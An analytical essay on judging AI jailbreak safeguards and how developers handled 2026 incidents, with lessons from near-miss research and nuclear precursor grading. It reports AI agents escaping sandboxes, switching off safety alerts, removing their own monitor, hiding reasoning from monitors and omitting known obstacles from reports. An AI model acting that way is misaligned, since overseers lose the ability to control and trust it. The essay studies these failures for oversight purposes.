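In a laboratory replica, researchers know how many times they ran the test and can count every failure. A company that guards a public model against jailbreaks sees only the attempts its safeguards notice. It can count the requests it blocked and the accounts it banned, but not the harmful requests that passed as ordinary ones. To judge the safeguards, it needs both numbers:

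share caught = caught ÷ (caught + missed).

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. If the old safeguards blocked 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new ones block 1,000, the new ones may be catching every harmful request, or they may be catching the same tenth as before, out of 10,000. Some of the extra blocks will also be mistakes, since OpenAI chose cautious settings that it acknowledges get in the way of legitimate users.

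OpenAI also gives a more useful figure. It assembled a set of difficult conversations, had experts check them, and measured *recall*, the share that its monitoring flagged. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for hacking. OpenAI could count the misses because it had chosen the examples, which came from borderline real traffic, cases its investigators had found, and synthetic conversations written to fill the gaps. The set would not include a kind of attack that nobody at the company had thought of.

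If an attack needs many requests and the monitor judges each one independently, a monitor with 80.6% recall will probably catch at least one. It would miss three harmful requests in a row about 0.7% of the time, and ten in a row less than once in ten million. But the misses may not be independent. A *universal jailbreak* works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, so an attacker who gets one request through may get the rest through too. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work for a single task.

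### Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers

Anthropic tested its defenses against universal jailbreaks by paying people to find one. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company trained classifiers to screen requests and replies, using examples that Claude helped write from a list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

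| | Private bounty | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The private bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. Anthropic then improved the system and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, a reduction of about 95%. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by too little to distinguish from chance. This test is much more informative than a count of blocked requests, because Anthropic also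 knew how many prompts got through, about 440.

In the first five days of the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system may have been no weaker than during the private bounty, which could have missed universal jailbreaks by chance. If people find one per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour search will find none about 44% of the time. By the rule of three, the private result was consistent with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. The bounty's clean record was good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it did little to show that none existed.

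The private result also depended on what counted as a success. Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that answered only some of the ten questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The results of the public challenge support his objection. Three of the four people who passed every level used methods that Anthropic did not accept as universal, though it called one of them borderline. Under the private rules, none of the three would have counted as a success, even though they had obtained detailed answers to every question.

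Anthropic argues that the public challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and fix the gaps those people found. Both points are fair, but the challenge also gave successful attackers a reason to come forward, while a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

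Even in the challenge, Anthropic needed a reliable way to tell whether a jailbreak had succeeded. The grader was a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of the answers. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

### Every system AISI tested could be broken

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers its experts extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had become harder. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked one leading system's answers about biological misuse. Doing the same to another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

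The forty-fold rise is evidence that safeguards can improve. AISI knew how long its experts had worked and when they succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on what a company noticed. Several companies had also added layers of defense during this period, which plausibly explains the improvement.

The fortyfold increase in the time AISI's experts needed to develop a jailbreak is evidence that finding a new one had become harder. This helps protect against people with little skill or patience, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The increase does not mean that attacks succeed a fortieth as often, because attackers can copy an existing jailbreak. If 100 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the development time averages about four minutes each. The benefit therefore depends partly on how quickly the company discovers the jailbreak and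 blocks it.

AISI claims only that strong safeguards can delay when dangerous abilities become easily and widely available, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare. It also notes that its measure covers only whether the model complied, not whether the answers were correct or a novice could use them.

The improvement was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies credits the gains to companies' investment in defenses, since more capable models were barely harder to jailbreak than less capable ones. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be as hard to jailbreak as its current one.

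AISI had not published a second edition of its trends report by late November 2026, but other results from that year support the same conclusion. In February, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure of how hard an attack is. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. It had information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live feedback on how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. These results can't be compared directly with the seven-hour figure, which was for biology.

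Later in July, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested the same model and found nothing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group ran 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four models. The group counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking.

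| Model | Universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The zeros show that Anthropic and OpenAI had defended their models against known techniques much better than the other two developers had. But AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the zeros did not mean that it had none. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

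### Repairing the jailbreak that someone reported

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can usually block it and measure how well the fix works. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same share as without one. With the safeguards on, the figure was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI says the 0% result applies only to that attack. It had also worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI still expected to find similar ones.

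A more public case followed Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the United States government imposed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

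Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor, because less capable models found the same flaws and all eight it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, little harm could have followed, but the original safeguards had still failed, and researchers at another company discovered the failure. Like OpenAI's 0%, the 99% covers only one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

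### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many deer live in a forest without seeing them all. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many deer in a second catch have marks. Software engineers use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many faults remain in a program. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) studies the simplest version, in which two people search the same material.

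Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in an AI system's safeguards, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it finds about 30% of all flaws, its own 30 must be about 30% of the total, which is therefore 100. In general,

estimated total = (found by first team × found by second team) ÷ found by both.

Together, the teams have found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unseen. With only 12 shared flaws, the estimate is rough, and chance alone could easily make the total of 100 too high or too low by 30.

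The estimate also assumes that the teams search independently. If both learned from the same published jailbreaks, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. The overlap grows, and the estimate shrinks:

| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 200 | 136 |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 |

In the last row, the developer would think it had nearly finished, but the teams may only have looked in the same places. If another 100 flaws exist that neither team's methods could reveal, the teams will still report 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate will still be 100 rather than 200. If the teams instead divide the work between them, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high.

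In software, capture-recapture usually seems to underestimate the number of faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that it underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimate by correcting it with past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. The estimate of 42 unseen flaws from two teams is therefore better read as a rough minimum.

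AI developers already use enough teams to try this. Four private organizations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards before its release, and Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank outside testers, including AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI, for attacking versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers. OpenAI does not publish how many flaws each of the four teams found or how many flaws more than one team found. The teams are also not very independent, since many have worked with OpenAI over several launches and all received the same inside view of the monitor.

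To use this method, a developer would have to give every team the same frozen version of its system. OpenAI fixed problems while its testers were still working, and once the company repairs a flaw that the first team reported, the second team can't find it. The developer would also have to decide what counts as one flaw. On Grok 4.5, FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks by random search and 385 by expert-guided search, which add up to its total of 448 different jailbreaks. This suggests that no attack was on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. But FAR.AI was counting combinations of techniques, and many combinations may exploit the same weakness, so the developer should compare weaknesses instead.

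### Reports of disrupted misuse

Companies also publish accounts of misuse they detected and stopped, such as Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign GTG-1002. Other defenders can learn from these reports what to look for. But the reports include only misuse that was caught, and large, persistent misuse like that campaign is the easiest to catch. Someone who asked a few well-disguised questions a month would be much less likely to appear in one.

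As with voluntary reports in aviation, a longer list the next year doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since the company may have improved its detection or broadened its definition of misuse. The number of banned accounts will also include some innocent people, since OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. People who are banned can still try other companies' models, and FAR.AI's results suggest that the same request would succeed on some of them.

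Companies could estimate how many jailbreaks they miss by comparing those their own monitoring catches with those reported from outside. Anthropic already has two sources of outside reports. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, it says it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it also invites people to report universal jailbreaks they come across on public platforms.

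Suppose a company banned 200 accounts in a year for one kind of misuse, and outsiders separately identified 20 such accounts, five of which the company had already banned. This would suggest that the company catches about a quarter of these accounts, so the estimated total would be 800, of which it missed 600. Only bans made before the outsiders' report should count, since otherwise every tip the company acted on would look like something its own monitoring had caught.

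Even a quarter is probably too high. People who boast on forums or attack many targets are easier for both the company and outsiders to notice, while someone who keeps a working jailbreak private may go unnoticed by both. The company could do this matching privately and publish only the share and the number of outside cases it is based on, without identifying any account.

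## Why organisations read near misses as successes, and whether AI developers have

If a company compared its bans with outside reports, it might learn that it misses three-quarters of the misuse it looks for. Its managers could still be reassured by the quarter they caught, and experiments suggest that many would be. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, have shown with several colleagues that people tend to count a lucky escape as a success and then take more risk.

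### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance, depending on which version of the story they read. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and the manager of the failed mission significantly lower. An organization that judges its managers this way has little reason to ask the lucky one what went wrong, so it may not learn from the near miss.

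The researchers then tested whether near misses change people's decisions, using a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might fail. In one experiment, everyone read the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices because the danger felt smaller to them.

That feeling could have been reasonable, since each survival is some evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt less danger without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest that people calculate probabilities by following rules but form a feeling of risk by association, and they associate a near miss with its good ending. So a manager may quote the correct odds of an accident and still act as though they were lower.

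Expertise doesn't prevent this. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes a study of hurricane decisions whose participants included members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had been through a near miss chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate when another hurricane threatened.

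A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see a "resilient" near miss, a disaster that did not occur, take more risk afterwards, while those who see a "vulnerable" one, a disaster that almost happened, take more precautions. AIHA points out that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event, and that people without safety training usually see it as resilient.

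Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gives an example from hospitals. Mistakes in infection control usually infect nobody, so staff may come to believe that there is plenty of room for error. With an Ebola patient there is much less, and the same mistake can kill.

OpenAI's outage of July 5 also has two accurate descriptions. In the first, staff discovered intruders on a server, shut it down the same day and fixed the vulnerability. In the second, agents had controlled the server for nine days, and staff noticed only because it crashed. Anyone who had read only the first would have found it easier to approve the restart of July 7.

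People also differ in how readily they see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures this tendency. Scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. A company could use the scale to choose someone who tends to see near misses this way, and have that person review each postmortem before managers approve a restart.

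Most of these experiments come from one group of researchers and involve hypothetical choices with little at stake. They show a tendency in individuals, but a company also has procedures, critics and lawyers. Tinsley herself attributes organizations' failure to learn partly to poor leadership and partly to psychology. The best evidence on whether real organizations behave like the participants comes from airlines.

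### What airlines learned from near misses

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used records from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines became safer after different kinds of event. The airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

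Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still, because that had not yet caused an accident. The researchers recommended re-examining events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that had become common.

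Madsen said in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. AI developers, who have only recently begun to publish their incidents, have less practice and would probably handle near misses worse.

AI developers' record in 2026 looks much like the airlines'. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, when the agents had not yet done obvious harm, and let the runs continue. OpenAI paused training after the breach of Hugging Face, which was clearly dangerous. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, much as airlines learn from each other's accidents.

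### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for what happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In *Normalization of Deviance*, Wright (2025) explains it as a change in a group's culture that makes firm rules seem more and more like suggestions.

The shuttle's designers had intended that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found an O-ring that gas had eroded. They studied it and decided that enough rubber remained, and NASA kept flying. From then on, engineers expected to see erosion, and the anomaly "became the new baseline" (Security Decision Science, *Normalization of Deviance*). When they found worse damage, they studied that too and widened the range they considered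 acceptable.

Each of these steps can look reasonable because people compare the new damage with the last damage they accepted rather than with the original design. Suppose engineers accept 10% more damage each time a flight returns safely, and a seal fails at twice the damage they first accepted. After seven increases, they are accepting 1.95 times the original amount, and every flight has returned safely. The eighth increase takes them to 2.14 times, which is enough for the seal to fail.

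The evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, on which gas had leaked badly past a seal. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The next day, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

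The evidence had looked weak partly because the discussion centered on flights with damaged seals, and one of those had been warm. The commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the booster joints | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or warmer | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. NASA would have learned more by asking what the undamaged flights had in common than by asking, as it did, whether the seals would again survive the kind of damage they had survived before.

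Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the risk was acceptable, because years of earlier decisions had made it seem normal. In the popular account of the accident, by contrast, managers knowingly risked the crew's lives under pressure to keep to the schedule. Vaughan found that the schedule did matter, but mainly by influencing what everyone considered reasonable.

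Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat language model output as reliable when it isn't, especially if an attacker can plant instructions in the text a model reads. They let that output trigger real actions, usually without incident, and then relax their checks or drop human review because "it worked last time." Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

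Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about such attacks before one caused serious economic harm. The analogy may understate the problem. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters after each flight and measure the erosion, but a company that isn't looking for planted instructions may not know that anyone has tried them.

OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its hacking test continue could be an example of normalization, if staff had grown used to alarms from that test. Checking this would require knowing how many earlier alarms staff had dismissed.

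### The pauses of 2026

Complacent companies don't usually stop profitable work, and AI developers stopped some of theirs several times in 2026:

| What the company stopped | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Resumed after two weeks |
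| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Resumed August 28 |
| Anthropic's outside hacking evaluations and its riskier training environments | Its models' intrusions into real organizations | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access in September | Resumed October 1 |
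| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Trouble staying within what users had authorized | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had slowed down to strengthen its safeguards and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The company said this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research." Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the August pause was only partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. But OpenAI was responding to an event that had caused limited damage, as people do when they see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability.

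The pauses were also short. Agents had been leaving notes on OpenAI's package server for about eight weeks before the people responsible for incidents learned of it, so two quiet weeks in August could not have shown that no similar problem remained. The length of a pause matters less, though, than what a company must show before ending it. After the July outage, OpenAI resumed testing once it had rebuilt a server. After the September incident, it cut off internet access for training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments.

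These agents succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes an OpenAI statement that they had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported them to the software's makers. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also made other companies safer. The exercise is a much better basis for resuming training than a period without incidents, because OpenAI had created bad conditions on purpose.

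OpenAI also described the exercise as "providing evidence about the protections we already had in place," because the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The claim is narrow because "trivially" excludes the kind of route that persistent agents found in July after hours of searching. The result is some evidence for the monitors, which apparently saw what the agents were doing, but not for the sandboxes the agents escaped from.

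There are also reasons to doubt the monitors. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. They had found these in a pilot review earlier in the year, so OpenAI may have fixed some before October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Two days after OpenAI resumed training, one of its agents switched off safety alerts, and three days later another removed its own monitor.

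### The models released in November

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the clearest sign that near misses had changed the company's behavior. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI explaining that the model fell short at staying within its authorization and at reporting its work to users. By withholding it, OpenAI gave up a product in a year of fierce competition.

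Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the results OpenAI published with it. On most alignment tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1, although it isn't clear how severe either was. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had also found that it was easier to jailbreak, and adjusted its refusals in response.

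OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this, but the regressions weaken its reassuring result, because a model that recognizes more tests can earn the same score while behaving worse elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose the old model recognized 80% of tests and the new one recognizes 90%, and neither misbehaves when it recognizes one. If both misbehave in 1% of all tests, the rate of misbehavior in unrecognized tests has doubled, from 5% to 10%. OpenAI's actual recognition rates may be higher or lower.

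A standard of "about as good as the last model" also leaves room for the drift that Vaughan described. Each release can be slightly worse than the one before on some measure and still seem acceptable by comparison. OpenAI also has fixed thresholds. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking, which requires its strongest safeguards, and the model was its first release to reach High for AI self-improvement. But those thresholds measure what a model can do, so a fixed limit on how often a model may evade its monitors would protect better against drift.

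Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 among the month's other releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing after the incidents of the summer and autumn, though this does not show that any particular release was a mistake.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had anticipated something like this in a 2024 post. He doubted that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to withdraw it. He imagined a company whose models already did most of its research, so that withdrawing them would be very expensive. He expected people to disagree about what a single attempt meant, and worried that the company would keep using the models.

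OpenAI did better than that in one respect. Within days of learning what its agents had done, it stopped training and running the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. But it did not stop work on other models for long, and by September it was selling a more capable one. This was also an easier case than the one Shlegeris had in mind, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI gave up far less by withdrawing an unreleased model than it would have by withdrawing a product.

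### Complacency or competition

The companies may have returned to work so quickly because their leaders felt safer than they should have, like the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. Or the leaders may have understood the danger and continued because their rivals were continuing. In the first case, the companies need a more accurate view of their incidents. In the second, they need some assurance that their rivals will slow down as well.

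The leaders' statements point to competition rather than complacency. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models, though he said this "does not mean halting model training." In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits for the whole industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well developers understand their models. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a skeptical article, quotes both. They don't sound complacent, since they want limits on everyone, including themselves. The companies' commercial position also fits with competition as the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

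But executives' statements are weak evidence here. Dillon and Tinsley's participants could feel safer without lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so an executive could describe the danger accurately and still underrate it when making decisions. A company that calls for common limits also gives up little until rivals or governments accept them.

Precautions that would have taken little time or money are more informative. Competition can explain why a company resumes a training run worth many millions of dollars, but it does not explain well why OpenAI's staff let a single evaluation continue on June 27, or why nobody at Anthropic or its contractor noticed for more than six months that test environments were connected to the internet. Stopping one test or checking one connection would not have made either company fall behind its competitors. Complacency fits these cases better,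 although competition may have contributed by making staff too busy to check.

After July, the balance between the two explanations shifts. The companies took easy precautions and some demanding ones, and the steps they avoided were mostly those that would have let a rival get ahead. Vaughan's work suggests that the two explanations can't be separated completely, because people under pressure to continue tend to settle on standards that let them continue. Developers also have a respectable reason to resume, since they may honestly conclude that their repairs have made the risk acceptable, and they can't study how their newest models behave without running them. That reason is only as good as the evidence for the repairs, which outsiders mostly haven't been able to check.

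Many employees of AI developers don't accept that contained misbehavior proves existing safeguards work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources said the models had been hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

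These two complaints correspond to the two explanations, since being out of touch is a form of complacency and putting profit first is not. Feynman found a similar gap at NASA, where engineers' estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle were about 1,000 times higher than management's. But the comparison is limited because the article's sources were anonymous and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article shows that serious concern exists, but not how common it is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, expressed the same concern publicly in September, writing that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

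Some insiders suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. This would protect the public from jailbreaks and misuse, but it would do little about escaping agents. Only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened in ordinary deployment, and the models behind the worst incidents had fewer safeguards because they were being tested. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work even at a cost to itself. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

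### What governments did

If competition is the main problem, governments are better placed than companies to solve it, because they can bind every developer in their territory. The US federal government mostly declined to do so. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes." On September 29, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which the industry promised to "self-police," in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

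The same administration had acted much faster in June, when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's release over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. It kept the controls for 18 days, so it was willing to interrupt a developer's business when a specific weakness alarmed it. The breach of Hugging Face was more serious, yet the main federal response described here was an unenforceable agreement.

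IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that after Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. A day before the article, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to Business Standard.

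Binding limits would also make it easier to tell whether a developer resumed work out of complacency or because of competition. If every developer had to stop after a serious escape until independent reviewers had checked the repairs, none could claim that it had to resume before its rivals did. A company that still wanted to restart after 11 days would have to justify the decision by its safeguards alone.

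## How nuclear power and aviation grade near misses

To justify a restart by its safeguards alone, a company would have to know how close the last incident came to disaster and which safeguards were still working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated this for reactor incidents since 1979, starting a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. A similar but harmless incident had happened earlier at another reactor.

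### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In the type of reactor at both plants, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on the pressurizer opens, and it should close again when the pressure falls.

On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off the water to one steam generator. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open. NRC's data sheet, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, records that cooling water escaped for about 25 minutes before an operator realized the valve was open and shut a second valve, the block valve. The reactor was undamaged.

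A gauge had misled the operators, who judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge read full while the reactor was losing water, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They turned the pumps on again only after the level collapsed.

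Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The two events started almost identically, according to an editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the Davis-Besse shift supervisor.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | About 9% | About 97% |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
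| Emergency pumps | Operators turned them off, then on again | Operators cut the flow back sharply |
| Block valve | Closed after about 25 minutes | Closed after more than two hours |
| Result | No damage | About half the core melted |

The block valve and the operator who closed it did limit the harm at Davis-Besse, but the event was still a narrow escape. The reactor was half a year old, was running at very low power and had built up little of the residual heat that can melt a core after shutdown. Nobody had arranged those conditions as a safeguard, and at full power, closing the valve after 25 minutes might have been too late.

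Some people recognized this at the time. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the same event at full power could well have damaged the core. He proposed a clear rule for when operators could turn off the emergency pumps, but it did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident. *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, a 1979 NRC memorandum by Denton, responded to newspaper reports that the company had found useful information and not passed it on to operators.

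Staff at Davis-Besse watched for more false signals, planned new alarms and installed a relay that had been missing from the relief valve's control circuit. Like OpenAI's rebuilt package server, these equipment repairs fixed what had visibly broken. Operators at other plants still had the same misleading gauge and the same training.

### From an event report to a score

In September 1978, an outside review group recommended that the NRC analyze precursors with the methods it used to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Nobody had scored the Davis-Besse event before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, and a later NRC staff paper attributes the decision to the review group's recommendation. The program published its first report, covering 1969 to 1979, in June 1982. The report's reviewers examined about 19,400 event reports and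 found 169 precursors, according to Sattison (2004) in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*.

Grading starts with reports that nuclear plants must file by law whenever a safety function fails or the plant departs from the terms of its license. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute" because the NRC stations inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside electricity, a leak of cooling water or the failure of an important safety system, and set aside reports that match none of them.

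According to Hunter (2025), in the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, plants filed 165 reports in 2024 and reviewers set aside 141 of them. NRC analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection.

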